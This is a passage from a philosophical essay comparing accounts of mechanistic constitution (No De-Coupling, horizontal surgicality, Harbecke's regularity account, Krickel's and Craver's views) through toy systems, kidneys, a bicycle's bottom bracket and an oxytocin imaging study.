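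Serban and Holm assess NDC as an account of evidence and stay neutral on whether constitution and causation are metaphysically distinct. If they are right, neuroscientists look for failures to separate phenomena from their parts, but it does not follow that constitution is the impossibility of separating them.

### Horizontal surgicality

Krickel had criticized Baumgartner and Casini, but later wrote *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel 2020) with them. The three say that the impossibility of ideal interventions "conclusively establishes" that mutual manipulability cannot define constitution. According to a footnote, Krickel still thinks the definition might be saved by giving the phenomenon several variables for its different phases. All three agree that constitution might be defined using interventions of some weaker kind.

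Woodward's looser interventions are not enough by themselves to define constitution. They are allowed to change two variables at once if one supervenes on the other, so an experimenter must already know which parts the phenomenon supervenes on, which is what a definition of constitution is supposed to determine.

Counting every common cause as an intervention is too permissive. In an amplifier with two transistors, changing the input voltage alters both the amplification and the temperature of a heat sink, which does no amplifying. A hammer can smash a transistor together with a second heat sink that isn't connected to anything. The first example suggests that the part and the whole must change at the same time, and the second suggests that the intervention must not hit several parts at once.

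Baumgartner and colleagues build both restrictions into a definition. An intervention I on a part φ of ψ is horizontally surgical with respect to ψ if and only if:

- (i) I is a cause of φ;
- (ii) if I changes both φ and ψ, the two changes are simultaneous;
- (iii) I directly causes at most one behaviour on each level below ψ.

Levels here are levels of parts, so the phenomenon's direct parts are one level down, their direct parts are two levels down, and so on. The intervention is surgical within each level but unavoidably acts on several levels at once.

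They then prove by elimination that if such an intervention changes both φ and ψ, φ is a constituent of ψ. Suppose a needle pinches a rat's hippocampus and changes both the map it is generating and the oxygen level in a blood vessel, and that the oxygen level is not a constituent of the map-making.

1. Every change in a phenomenon is realized by a simultaneous change in some constituent on each lower level. So something else on the same level as the blood vessel must have changed too, such as the firing of neurons.
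2. The firing and the oxygen level changed at the same time, and simultaneous changes do not cause one another.
3. The needle therefore changed both of them directly.
4. So the needle had two direct effects on one level and was not horizontally surgical.

Because a horizontally surgical intervention changes only one part on a given level, that part must realize the change in the phenomenon.

This result recovers much of what Craver wanted, since one suitable intervention can establish that a part is a constituent. It does not contradict the claim in Baumgartner and Casini's 2017 paper that no crucial experiment is possible, because the two rest on different premises. NDC does not use simultaneity, whereas the proof assumes that simultaneous changes are never cause and effect and that phenomena have constituents on every lower level. Someone who doubts those assumptions has no reason to accept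 the proof's conclusion.

The proof is also hard to use. An experimenter would have to know that the needle directly changed only one thing on each level, which means ruling out direct changes to things nobody measured. Many neurons in the hippocampus work in parallel, and changing a single one may leave the map unchanged. One could treat the firing of a whole group as a single behaviour, but the experiment would then show only that the group matters.

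Baumgartner and colleagues find it "tempting" to go further and define constituents as the parts on which some possible horizontally surgical intervention also changes the phenomenon. They do not fully defend this step. They compare it to Woodward's theory, which has trouble with causes that nobody could ideally intervene on, such as the moon as a cause of the tides. Their definition might miss some constituents in the same way, but, unlike Craver's, it does not imply that there are none.

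In the comments on Piccinini's post, Krickel compared this approach with her own. Her account suits cases in which the component changes before the whole does, as with a car's engine and the car's movement. It may not capture the turning of the wheels, which changes at the same time as the car's movement. She said horizontal surgicality has the opposite problem. Neither account seems to cover every component of even a simple mechanism, which is a serious fault in a definition but not in a test.

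### What these authors say about the regularity account

None of these authors argues against the regularity account at length. Krickel sets it aside in a footnote, as one way of rejecting the idea of defining constitution through interventions. Baumgartner and colleagues list Harbecke and Couch among those who gave up on interventions after the problems with mutual manipulability. In the discussion of Piccinini's post, Krickel says that one can interpret Harbecke's regularities as a metaphysical account of what constitution is, and agrees that mutual manipulability does not provide one.

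Serban and Holm see some common ground, since Harbecke also accepts that inferences to constitution are inductively risky. They find his rules of inference more fine-grained than NDC, but think NDC avoids the general problems of regularity theories of causation. It may not avoid all of them, because Baumgartner and Casini have to explain what makes a coupling impossible to break rather than just never broken, much as Harbecke has to explain what makes a regularity lawful rather than accidental.

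In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Baumgartner and Casini allow that Krickel's or Harbecke's theory might achieve what Craver wanted. But their suspicion that Harbecke models constitution too closely on causation extends to Krickel. It is more plausible in her case, because two of her three conditions are causal claims, whereas Harbecke's three clauses borrow the logical structure of Mackie's theory of causation without mentioning causes. Krickel can answer that the relation her conditions help to define cannot itself be causal, because it holds between a component and a whole that overlap. NDC also mentions causes, and nobody could apply its Coupling condition without first knowing what causes the phenomenon.

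NDC is in some ways closer to Harbecke's account than to Craver's. NDC and Harbecke's account both require constituents to be parts of the phenomenon, and both exclude redundant parts, but they define redundancy differently. For Harbecke, a factor is redundant if the remaining factors still guarantee the phenomenon. For Baumgartner and Casini, it is redundant if every cause of the phenomenon still affects at least one of the remaining factors. A part could be redundant in one sense but not the other.

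## Whether the accounts pick out the same parts

Philosophers can define constitution differently and still pick out the same parts as constituents in every mechanism. One way to find out whether their accounts are rivals is to apply them all to the same system and compare the results.

Two accounts contradict each other about a part only if one implies that it is a component and the other implies that it is not. If one account leaves the question open, they do not conflict.

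### A phenomenon with a backup

Suppose a system has three parts, A, B and C, each either on or off. The phenomenon P occurs exactly when A and B are both on or C is on. The normal input switches on all three. There are eight possible combinations:

| Row | A | B | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | yes |
| 2 | on | on | off | yes |
| 3 | on | off | on | yes |
| 4 | on | off | off | no |
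| 5 | off | on | on | yes |
| 6 | off | on | off | no |
| 7 | off | off | on | yes |
| 8 | off | off | off | no |

To apply the regularity account, we look for the combinations that guarantee P. A and B together guarantee it (rows 1 and 2), but A alone does not (row 4), and neither does B (row 6), so AB is a minimally sufficient condition. C guarantees P by itself (rows 1, 3, 5 and 7), so it is another. P never occurs without at least one of the two, and both are needed, since omitting AB would leave row 2 uncovered and omitting C would leave rows 3, 5 and 7 uncovered. The formula P ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ C therefore meets the first two clauses of Harbecke's definition, and all three parts count as constituents if they also meet the part-whole clause.

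In row 1, that clause requires P to occupy the same region as A and B together, and also the same region as C. If C is somewhere else, a single occurrence of P cannot occupy both regions. Harbecke could say that P occurs twice, or he could let each region include the whole system.

With the normal input on, removing A leads to row 5, removing B to row 3, and removing C to row 2. P still occurs in all three rows, so every part fails the inhibition condition of matched interlevel experiments (MIE). With the input off, stimulating A alone or B alone does not produce P (rows 4 and 6), but stimulating C does (row 7). All three parts pass the top-down experiment, because the input switches each of them on while P occurs. MIE requires success in every experiment, so none of the parts meets its standard, including C, which fails only the inhibition condition.

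Craver's 2007 claim about irrelevance does not rule them out either, since top-down interventions succeed for all three. His sufficient condition may even admit C, because he allowed the bottom-up change to come from stimulation. That depends on whether the absence of the system's input is one of the conditions relevant to the explanation.

An experimenter who controls the backup gets a different result. Suppose B stays on and C stays off. The input then switches on A and P occurs, suppressing A stops P, and stimulating A without the input produces P. So A meets every condition of MIE. B does too if A stays on and C stays off, and C does if A stays off. The parts therefore failed MIE because they were manipulated one at a time, and this failure does not contradict the regularity account.

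The No De-Coupling theory (NDC) also counts all three parts as constituents. It requires a set of parts such that whenever something changes P, at least one part in the set also changes. Any one part would meet this requirement for the normal input, which affects all three, but other causes affect fewer parts. When B is on and C is off, something that switches only A changes P, so the set must include A. By the same reasoning, it must include B and C. These three parts are enough, because P cannot change unless one of them does. Causal betweenness also counts all three as constituents on the process reading, since for each part there is a background in which the input produces P through that part.

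Krickel's definition has the opposite result. It applies to particular runs of a system and requires a component to cause some later stage of the phenomenon. To test this, she holds the other causes at their actual values. In a normal run A, B and C are all on, so switching off any one of them makes no difference to any stage of P. None of the three is then a component in that run, although together they are all that makes P occur. Harbecke derives particular cases from the general pattern, so he would count all three. The two accounts therefore contradict each other, though perhaps this can be fixed. Theories of causation face the same problem when two stones hit a window at once, and Krickel could adopt whatever solution works there.

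### Kidneys and blood flow

A person's two kidneys back each other up in a similar way. Either one can regulate the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood plasma on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the concentration stays the same "unless we really tax the system", as Craver and colleagues put it. MIE therefore leaves open whether either kidney is a component, whereas causal betweenness and NDC count both as components. The regularity account also counts both, because each kidney belongs to its own minimally sufficient condition. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that this account may help with redundant mechanisms.

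Couch reaches the same verdict, but partly because he chose a convenient phenomenon. He asks whether one kidney is necessary for the amount of filtering "done by that kidney" on a particular occasion. It is, since no other kidney could have done that kidney's filtering. The answer is less clear for the concentration in the whole body. In row 1 of the toy system, A and B were not necessary for P because C was on, and C was not necessary because A and B were on. Couch's example of a structure with one idle part does not help with this case, because it contains only one sufficient mechanism.

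Craver excludes the extra blood that flows to the brain during a cognitive task from the mechanism because people could perform the task without it. But the body can also regulate its plasma after one kidney is removed. In both cases, the phenomenon affects the part but continues without it. If that were enough to exclude the extra blood flow, it would exclude each kidney too.

The difference appears when the experimenter also changes something else. If the right kidney is missing, the left one becomes indispensable. If Craver is right about the extra blood flow, it never becomes indispensable, whatever else the experimenter switches off. The regularity account therefore keeps the kidney and excludes the increase in blood flow. NDC does the same, because whatever changes the person's performance also changes the activity of neurons, so the increase adds nothing to the set. Only the increase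 is excluded, since a person with no blood reaching the brain could not perform the task.

Craver's assumption that experimenters prevent compensation helps with the kidneys. If the right kidney could work only as hard as before, removing the left one would presumably change the concentration. Krickel's definition also includes the left kidney, because she holds the right one at its actual level of activity. But preventing compensation does not help with the toy system, because C was already enough to produce P and does nothing new when A fails. The experimenter has to switch off a backup of this kind to reveal it.

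### Dead ends and chains

A dead end, or sterile effect, is something that a component causes but that does not itself contribute to the phenomenon, like the car's air conditioning. The extra blood flow is also a dead end if neural activity causes it and it does not contribute to the task. All of these definitions should exclude dead ends, but some cannot do so on their own.

Harbecke works through a mechanism with seven factors. F1 and F2 together produce F4, F3 produces F5 and F6, and F4 and F6 together produce F7. F7 leads to the behaviour by which researchers detect the phenomenon, and F5 is a dead end. Researchers cannot freely vary a cause and its effect together, so Harbecke forms groups in which no factor is an effect of another and runs difference tests within each group. Leaving out unknown background factors, he obtains five minimally sufficient conditions:

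- F1F2F3
- F1F2F6
- F3F4
- F4F6
- F7

Every factor except F5 appears at least once, so all the others count as constituents.

This result depends on cases in which F3 or F5 occurs without the other. If nothing ever interfered with the mechanism, F5 would occur exactly when F3 did. F1F2F5 would then guarantee the phenomenon just as F1F2F3 does, and F5, the dead end, would count as a constituent. Harbecke avoids this by assuming, in a footnote, that experimenters can change F5 directly without changing its cause. This leaves open what researchers can infer when they observe only normal operation.

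However, allowing direct changes creates a problem for the early links in the chain. If experimenters can switch on F7 directly, the phenomenon sometimes occurs without F1, F2 or F3. F7 covers those cases as well as every case that F1F2F3 covers, so F1F2F3 can be dropped from the list of alternatives. By the second clause of the definition, F1, F2 and F3 would then not be constituents. Harbecke's method avoids this because he tests one group at a time against a fixed background, in which nobody changes F7 directly. But his definition does not mention groups or fixed backgrounds, so it seems to need this restriction added to give the results he wants.

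NDC has similar trouble. Its minimality condition puts early links in doubt, as with the car's engine, and it can also admit dead ends. Suppose A in the toy system also switches on a fourth part, D, which has no effect on P. Baumgartner and Casini would drop D from the set because A already covers the same causes. But one could instead drop A and keep D, since everything that changes P by way of A also changes D. The set {D, B, C} would then qualify, and D would count as a constituent.

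The definition excludes D only if the coupling has to hold even when an experimenter keeps D fixed and switches A. P can then change while D, B and C stay the same, so {D, B, C} fails. The definition does not explicitly require this, but Baumgartner and Casini call for tests in "maximally diverse background conditions". Causal betweenness and Krickel's definition exclude D more simply, because D affects nothing that comes later.

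### The bicycle's bottom bracket

The table compares the verdicts, including those on a bicycle part that only some of the definitions count as a constituent. The last column assumes that experimenters manipulate one part at a time.

| Part | Regularity account | NDC | Causal betweenness | Krickel | MIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in a normal run | In | In | In | Out | Open |
| One of two kidneys | In | In | In | In | Open |
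| Extra blood flow and other dead ends | Out | Out | Out | Out | Open |
| Early link in a chain, such as a car's engine | In, if tested by group | Doubtful | In | In | In |
| Bottom bracket | In | Out | In, according to its defenders | Out | Open |

The bottom bracket is the fixed housing in the frame that holds the spindle joining the two pedal arms. Craver and colleagues treat pushing on the pedals as the input and the bicycle's forward motion as the output. The spindle is an easy case, because pedalling turns it and someone could drive the bicycle by turning it directly. The bracket is a harder case. Removing it or altering its shape stops pedalling from moving the bicycle, but nobody can drive a bicycle along a flat road by changing the bracket, and pedalling does not change the bracket's shape.

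The bracket therefore passes the inhibition experiment and fails the other two, and MIE leaves its status open. Craver's 2007 claims also leave it open, because the bracket succeeds in only one direction. He might have called it a background condition, as he did the heartbeat in word completion. Baumgartner and Casini point out that including the bracket departs from Craver's earlier view.

The regularity account seems to count the bracket as a constituent. Without it, loaded pedal arms, a spindle, a chain and wheels do not guarantee that the bicycle moves, so the bracket is a non-redundant element of the sufficient condition. Oxygen has the same role in Mackie's example of the house fire. The bracket only holds the spindle in place, but that should be enough. Although Harbecke describes his types as kinds of entity carrying out an activity, he sees no important ontological distinction between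 entities and activities.

The part-whole clause excludes the road, which is not part of the bicycle, but it may not exclude the temperature of the tyres. The tyres are within the region the bicycle occupies, and the bicycle could not be ridden far if they melted. So the regularity account may admit more standing conditions than its defenders would like.

NDC excludes the bracket, but Baumgartner and Casini's reason, that it shares no causes with the movement, is hard to accept. A few pages earlier, they say that the bracket causally influences the movement and that rust can affect how well the bracket works. Rust that seizes the bracket stops the bicycle, so the bracket and the movement share a cause.

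Minimality provides a better reason to exclude the bracket. Rust that seizes the bracket also stops the spindle, so a set containing the spindle does not need the bracket. Minimality also answers Krickel's objection that accounts based on common causes cannot separate components from background conditions such as the heartbeat. Anything that prevents word completion by stopping the heart also changes what the neurons do, so the heartbeat is redundant in a set that includes the neurons' activity. But the same reasoning casts doubt on whether the car's engine is a component.

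If the bracket is not a constituent, its relevance to the cycling needs another explanation. Casini and Baumgartner distinguish causal background conditions from the parts constitutively responsible for a phenomenon, and the bracket could be such a condition. But they also assume that parts do not cause the wholes they overlap with, and the bracket's holding of the spindle overlaps with the cycling. They could say that the bracket's state at one moment causes the movement a moment later, but the same is true of the spindle, so this would not explain why only the spindle is a constituent.

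Craver and colleagues include the bracket because every mechanism they know of relies on stable structures. A touch makes the worm's ALML neuron fire, for example, but does not create the neuron. An explanation that listed only what changes would leave out things the process needs. They define betweenness for events, such as the spindle's turning in the bracket, but extend the term to the things that take part in those events, so they call the bracket causally between the pedalling and the motion.

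Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between pedalling and moving only in space and time. The friction of the tyres and the weight of the frame are also involved in what happens between the two, and pedalling causes neither. They expect defenders to answer that the bracket belongs to whatever realizes or grounds the causal process. In that case, they argue, the bracket's relevance is not causal, so it still is not causally between anything. They are right about this, but the bracket could still be a component. If it is, causal betweenness cannot be the whole definition.

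Part of the disagreement depends on how one describes the candidate. If the candidate is the spindle's turning in the bracket, every account can admit it, because pedalling changes the turning and the turning moves the bicycle. Even the bracket alone responds to pedalling under some descriptions. Pedalling doesn't change its shape, but does change the force it exerts on the spindle.

The accounts still disagree about whether the bracket, described by its shape, is a component in its own right. It is one under the regularity account but not under NDC, and both are "if and only if" definitions. Further experiments on bicycles would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about what happens when someone removes the bracket, bends it or leaves it alone. MIE is compatible with either answer.

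## Whether interventions can serve as the test for a regularity definition

If the regularity account defines constitution and interventions supply the evidence for it, then manipulating a part must reveal whether that part is a non-redundant element of a sufficient condition. Manipulation can do this partly because it produces more kinds of case for researchers to observe. Without interventions, they often see too few to tell which conditions are sufficient.

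### The missing rows

In the earlier system, P occurs exactly when A and B are both on or C is on. The normal input switches on all three parts together, so someone who only watches the system sees either all three parts on and P occurring, or all three off and P not occurring. Three equally simple but false theories fit these data: P occurs exactly when A is on, exactly when B is on, or exactly when C is on. The true formula fits too, but a method that removes whatever the data don't require would never produce it, because A alone already covers every observed case.

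The experimenter can observe the six missing cases by manipulating one part at a time. P continues when she switches off any one part, which refutes the three simple theories. When the input is off and she switches on one part at a time, only C produces P. She has now seen all eight combinations, and the true formula follows from them.

Under matched interlevel experiments (MIE), the same manipulations did not settle the status of any of the three parts. MIE requires each part to pass every experiment separately, whereas on the regularity account, one collects the results in a single table and looks for the formula that fits them. An experiment in which the phenomenon continues undisturbed counts as a failure under MIE, but its result still adds a row to the table.

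This advantage shrinks as systems grow. A system of n parts that don't affect one another has 2ⁿ combinations, but switching single parts on or off covers only 2n + 2 of them. That is all eight combinations for three parts, but only 22 of 1,024 for ten.

Top-down experiments add almost nothing to the table, because switching the input on and off produces only two cases, both of which could have been observed without intervening. So if interventions are the test for a regularity, most of the evidence comes from bottom-up experiments, the other half of Craver's pair.

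### Harbecke's difference test

Harbecke has a rule for drawing such inferences, which he adapts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference. It has three premises:

1. A complete constitutive condition guarantees the phenomenon, and the phenomenon never occurs without one.
2. The situations under comparison are homogeneous, meaning roughly that they differ in no relevant factor except the one under test.
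3. The phenomenon has some constitutive condition on the level in question, though researchers may not yet know anything that belongs to it.

Suppose the phenomenon occurs when φ is present and not when φ is absent. The first premise implies that the situation with φ contains a complete condition and the situation without φ contains none. The second implies that φ is the only relevant difference between them. So φ must belong to the complete condition, and it can't be redundant, because the rest of the condition was also present in the situation without φ and wasn't enough to produce the phenomenon. Researchers may then replace the unknown condition X with φX′, where X′ stands for the rest of the condition.

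The complementary reading needs this inference because it shows why a part that passes the test is a non-redundant element of a sufficient condition. A part that fails the test may still be such an element. If the phenomenon occurs both with and without φ, a backup may be hiding φ's contribution. If it occurs in neither case, some other element of the condition may be missing.

Harbecke's example is the oxytocin experiment by Domes and colleagues. The amygdala activation relevant to empathy and trust supposedly occurred only in the oxytocin group, so Harbecke infers that the activity of oxytocin partially constitutes that activation.

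Domes, Heinrichs and colleagues report nearly the opposite in *Oxytocin Attenuates Amygdala Responses to Emotional Faces Regardless of Valence*. Thirteen healthy men each took oxytocin in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart. Forty-five minutes after each dose, they lay in a scanner and judged whether faces were male or female. After the placebo, the right amygdala responded more to fearful, angry and happy faces than to neutral ones. After oxytocin, this extra response disappeared. For angry faces, it fell from 8.03 to 0.11 in the units of the analysis. The men's mood and accuracy did not change, and the experiment did not measure empathy or trust.

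When the result is reported correctly, the test supports a different conclusion. The response occurred without the added oxytocin but not with it, so the sufficient condition includes the absence of the extra hormone. An absence fits awkwardly into a definition whose types are kinds of entity carrying out an activity. The mistake doesn't affect the logic of the test, but correcting it leaves Harbecke without his main example of the test in use.

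The experiment also shows that the test needs a good deal of other evidence. A nasal spray given 45 minutes earlier is a cause of what happens in the scanner, but that does not establish that oxytocin acting in the amygdala is part of the response, and the scanner measured blood oxygen, not oxytocin. Homogeneity is also uncertain. Comparing each man with himself removes many differences between people, but a scan of the whole brain, analysed with a lenient threshold, also found less activity after oxytocin in frontal and temporal areas and in the brainstem. The hormone may have affected the amygdala through one of these.

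Harbecke accepts that nobody can control every factor and that researchers therefore know only inductively whether two situations are homogeneous. He regards this as a practical problem, not a flaw in the method, which is fair because tests of ordinary causal claims have the same problem.

### Parts that cause one another

To test several factors together, researchers need to see them in every combination, but causal connections between the factors make this difficult. Suppose F2 causes F4, F4 causes F7, and F7 causes the behaviour by which researchers detect the phenomenon. Blocking F2 also removes F7, so they never see F7 without F2. If they restore F7 artificially, the behaviour returns and F2 appears to make no difference.

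Harbecke (2018), in *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors*, responds by testing the factors in groups, as he did for the seven-factor mechanism with a dead end. He calls factors independently instantiable if none is an effect of another, and he calls a set of such factors from a single mechanism a mechanism slice. The largest slices in the seven-factor mechanism have three, four, two, three and two members, so there are 40 combinations to test instead of the 128 possible with all seven factors.

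The procedure also rules out a causal chain that runs in the same place as the phenomenon without contributing to it. Researchers can vary the chain's members independently of the real components, and the behaviour stays the same.

### How much the method presupposes

To form these sets, researchers must already know which factors affect which. Some critics, including Alexander Gebharter, object that the method therefore presupposes the knowledge it should deliver. Once researchers know all the causal connections, they also know the components and do not need a separate test of constitution.

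Harbecke concedes the point for cases where researchers know every connection within a mechanism. If varying each element then changes the behaviour, they can infer that every element located where the phenomenon occurs is a constituent. But he replies that scientists almost never know this much. His method requires them to know only which factors are causally independent, and testing a single factor doesn't require even that. He adds that the method is restricted to independent factors because researchers usually detect a cognitive phenomenon through its output. If they could observe the phenomenon directly, they could restore F7 and still see whether the loss of F2 had changed it.

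This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but the method still needs facts about independence, and Harbecke acknowledges that he has no theory of causation to supply them. He suggests borrowing a regularity theory and doubts that probabilistic or interventionist theories would be useful, because different slices might give the behaviour different probabilities. That is a reason to avoid probabilistic theories, but it doesn't count against using interventions to find out which factors are independent.

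Later work on the method makes the need for interventions clearer. Mierau and colleagues describe factors on one level where D and E together produce H, F and G together produce I, and a further factor J depends on all of these. If H always accompanies D and E, and I always accompanies F and G, four conditions for J fit the data equally well:

- D, E, F and G
- D, E and I
- F, G and H
- H and I

Their program reports all the models that fit such a table, and the number of models grows quickly as factors are added. They note that researchers can shorten the list by adding causal knowledge, but the program is meant to provide that knowledge. Preferring simpler models may also shorten the list, though they think the choice then depends partly on the researchers' interests and abilities. They conclude that researchers can assume the true model is on the list but may never know which one it is.

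That conclusion is too pessimistic where researchers can intervene. Suppose an experimenter switches off H while D, E, F, G and I stay on. J should stop if its condition includes H, and otherwise continue. Switching off I while the rest stay on tests in the same way whether the condition includes I, so two experiments reduce the four candidate conditions to one. The data were ambiguous because they lacked those two rows. These are causal conditions, but the same shortage of rows affects conditions for constitution.

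A related objection is that the tests find only causes. If changing a part changes the phenomenon's output, one could say that the part causes the output, without appealing to constitution. Harbecke replies that a cause must be proportional to its effect. If a fuse blows whenever the current exceeds 13 amps, the cause is that the current exceeded 13 amps, not that it was exactly 14.2. He thinks the microscopic parts of a cognitive mechanism are often too fine-grained to count as causes of a person's behaviour.

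Someone who wants to combine the two accounts can't accept this reply. On the view that constitution is causal betweenness, a part is relevant because it helps cause the output. If receptors are too small to cause a rat's arrival at the platform, they don't lie causally between anything and that arrival, so they aren't components. The reply is also doubtful in itself, because on Woodward's theory the receptors are a cause if intervening on them changes where the rat swims.

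One version of the objection divides the phenomenon into stages, much as Krickel's definition does, and treats each part as a cause of some later stage. Harbecke has a better reply to this version. He says that for many cognitive phenomena, researchers cannot identify the stages. One of his examples is a person's tendency to conform to a group, which shows up only in what the person finally does. His reply is plausible for conformity but less so for the water maze, where anyone can watch the animal enter, turn and arrive.

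### Whether fat hands spoil the test

The objection that interventions on mechanisms are fat-handed also applies to Harbecke's test. Baumgartner and Casini hold that a purely causal model fits the test's results just as well as a model that includes constitution does, even when the situations are perfectly homogeneous.

Harbecke answers with his first premise. Suppose a researcher changes F5, which is a dead end, and the phenomenon changes as well.

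1. The phenomenon can't change in this way unless one of its constituents changes.
2. F5 isn't a constituent, so something else on the lower level must have changed.
3. F5 has no influence on the constituents, so that change had another source.
4. The two situations therefore differed in more than F5 and its effects, and were not homogeneous.

A false positive thus shows that the experimenter failed to meet the test's conditions, not that the conditions are too weak.

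The reply works, and Baumgartner and Casini can't easily reject it, because they also hold that a phenomenon can't change without a change in its constituents. If the phenomenon changed and only one part changed on the lower level, that part must be one of the constituents. In 2020 they and Krickel used much the same reasoning in their proof about horizontally surgical interventions. A model that contains only common causes still fits the correlations, but it leaves out an assumption that both sides share. The test can't persuade someone who doubts that the phenomenon has any constituents on that level, which Harbecke openly assumes in the third premise.

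Homogeneity has to allow changes downstream of the tested factor, because altering a real component also alters whatever that component affects. But stopping a person's heart also prevents her from completing words, by changing what her neurons do. A positive result therefore shows only that a factor is either a constituent or a cause of one. The part-whole clause has to distinguish the two, and it can do so only if researchers have already decided which region the phenomenon fills.

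### Which cases the regularity covers

So far, interventions look like a suitable test for a regularity definition. The two accounts are harder to combine when we ask what the test is supposed to show. The first question is whether the regularity covers only actual cases.

Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, follows the philosopher Holly Andersen in treating the regularity of mechanisms as "actual and not counterfactual". On this view, a mechanism is regular if it has many actual instances. The view is attractive because philosophers have struggled to explain what makes claims about unrealized cases true. Krickel also finds it plausible for biology, where natural selection makes members of a species alike, so their mechanisms have many instances.

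But actual cases aren't enough for Harbecke's definition. Suppose nobody had ever experimented on the system with parts A, B and C. P would then occur in every actual case where A is on, so A would be sufficient for P by itself. The first experimenter to switch on A alone would make this claim false, when she should be discovering that it was already false.

The regularity must therefore cover possible cases, including combinations that nobody has produced. Harbecke's appeal to laws of nature already suggests this. But the definition then includes counterfactuals like those in Woodward's theory, about what would happen if A were on and the other parts were off. The table of possible cases also implies what certain interventions would do. For example, if B is on and C is off, an intervention that removes only A will stop P.

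Using interventions to test a regularity definition brings the two accounts closer, but they still differ. The regularity account needs no intervention on the whole, so the argument that defeated Craver's 2007 definition still doesn't apply to it. It can also use cases that no experimenter produced, such as a mutant born without some part. And if the law connecting the parts with P makes the claim of constitution true, that law explains why interventions on the parts succeed. A follower of Woodward could reply that the law merely summarizes what interventions would do. Experiments can't decide between these views, because both predict the same results.

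Considering too few cases makes a single part look sufficient when it isn't. But admitting every possible case excludes real components, because the early links of a chain become redundant once the definition counts cases in which someone switches on the last link directly. The definition needs a range of cases in between, which its three clauses don't specify.

Top-down experiments add few rows, but they might help here because they show which parts become active when the phenomenon comes about in its normal way. One could then restrict the regularity to cases that differ from normal operation only in the factors under test. In that case, Craver's top-down experiments would determine the range of cases, and his bottom-up experiments would supply the cases within it. Harbecke doesn't propose this, but he comes close to it when he tests one slice at a time against a fixed background.

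### General patterns and particular events

Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events, such as one worm's reversal after one touch, whereas Harbecke's definition concerns types. Confining each account to its own subject is not enough, because neither answers questions about the other's subject.

Suppose A, B and C are all on and P occurs. According to the formula, A and B together are sufficient for P, and so is C, but this doesn't determine which of them produced P this time. C may have acted first, so that P was complete before A and B could contribute, or A and B may have acted before C could. The regularity is the same in both cases, so a claim about this occasion needs information about the process that took place. Conversely, following one process from start to finish doesn't show which of its features would be needed on other occasions.

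The experiments suit claims about types better than claims about particular events. As with Krickel's mice, an experimenter has to compare different runs, often in different animals, and assume that they are alike in the respects that matter, which is Harbecke's homogeneity premise. So even if constitution holds between particular events, the evidence for it depends on a claim about what such events have in common.

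The accounts also disagree about what makes a claim of constitution true. Craver and colleagues hold that a productive process makes it true and that facts about manipulation are only evidence of that process. They would presumably say the same about regularities. If so, regularities are no better suited than mutual manipulability to define constitution. Harbecke's account needs no notion of production, which helps it with mechanisms that work by inhibition, since a missing signal can belong to a pattern even if it is hard to see how it produces anything. The production account deals better with one-off processes, which seem to have components whether or not anything similar ever happens again.

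### Mechanisms that usually fail

Both the difference test and the definition behind it assume that a complete mechanism guarantees its phenomenon, but many mechanisms don't seem to. When an electrical signal reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium enters, small sacs of transmitter fuse with the membrane, and the transmitter escapes. This sequence fails more often than it succeeds, yet neuroscientists accept it as the explanation of transmitter release.

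The philosopher James Bogen called it "an article of faith" that a fuller description would remove the exceptions, and Krickel agrees that an account of explanation shouldn't depend on the world being deterministic. Andersen would allow failures if researchers can identify what interfered, or if the mechanism succeeds at a steady rate. Krickel replies that scientists accept such explanations without knowing why the failures happen, and that the rate of release varies between nerve endings and over time. Requiring some minimum rate, such as 50 per cent, would be arbitrary.

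An old example suggests looking in the other direction. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, a form of paralysis, but everyone who has paresis had untreated syphilis first. The disease explains the paralysis because the paralysis always comes from it. This won't do as a general rule either, since dizziness, for instance, can come from low blood pressure, a disorder of the inner ear or too much alcohol. Krickel therefore makes both directions comparative. A type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if and only if at least one of these holds:

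- **Comparative regularity:** the mechanism brings about this phenomenon more often than it brings about any other.
- **Comparative reverse regularity:** this mechanism brings about the phenomenon more often than any other mechanism does.

Suppose 100 signals arrive and 20 lead to release. The mechanism meets the first condition if the other 80 have varied results, each less frequent than release, but not if all 80 count as a single result, "no release". Even then, it can meet the second condition, because most transmitter release happens this way and not through, say, a scientist's electrode. Krickel says the mechanism of cancer meets only the second condition. It usually leads to what researchers call occult cancer, but no other mechanism leads to cancer.

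The "no release" case shows that much depends on how one divides results into types, as Krickel acknowledges. Rare mechanisms with low success rates are another difficulty. If one form of long-term potentiation (LTP) is less common than the other and also fails most of the time, it meets neither condition, even though it is responsible for some LTP. Krickel proposes separating the contexts in which different mechanisms operate, as when insects and mammals see with different kinds of eye. This is harder when both mechanisms occur in the same part of the same brain.

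The proposal is still the most direct link between the two accounts, because it starts from particular events and ends with types. But it reverses Harbecke's order. Krickel assumes that we already know what it is for one event to constitute another, and uses frequencies only to say when a general explanation is true, so regularity no longer defines constitution. The proposal also concerns whole mechanisms, so it doesn't identify which parts of a mechanism are redundant.

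Harbecke could resist part of the argument from failure. The standard example is about causes of transmitter release, and Krickel extends it to constitution only tentatively. If a phenomenon supervenes on its organized parts, it can't be absent while they are all behaving as they do when it occurs. When a nerve signal fails to release transmitter, some step, such as the fusion of the transmitter sacs, didn't happen, so the complete mechanism didn't occur.

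This defence works for the mechanism as a whole but not for its parts. Harbecke counts early links as components because they are sufficient, together with background factors, for the phenomenon. If calcium entry leads to fusion only some of the time, and no hidden factor explains the difference, no condition built from the early links is sufficient for anything that depends on fusion, so those links would fail his first clause. A regularity definition that included them would have to replace sufficiency with probability, and the table of yes-or-no results would no longer be enough to test it.

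### The merger proposed in 2021

At the end of their 2021 paper, Craver and colleagues suggest that Mackie's conditions, as Couch and Harbecke use them, may be a good starting point for extending the paper's account from particular events to types. They find "something appealing" in the idea, but add that someone still has to show how the conditions would fit with that account.

Their short statement of the idea changes it by describing components as necessary parts of collections that are jointly sufficient to "produce" a phenomenon, whereas Harbecke's conditions are sufficient for the phenomenon without producing it. A merged account along their lines might hold that a type of activity is a component if it is a non-redundant element of some collection that, given the input, is sufficient to produce the output. This definition would explain why difference tests on the output are good evidence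 that an activity is a component.

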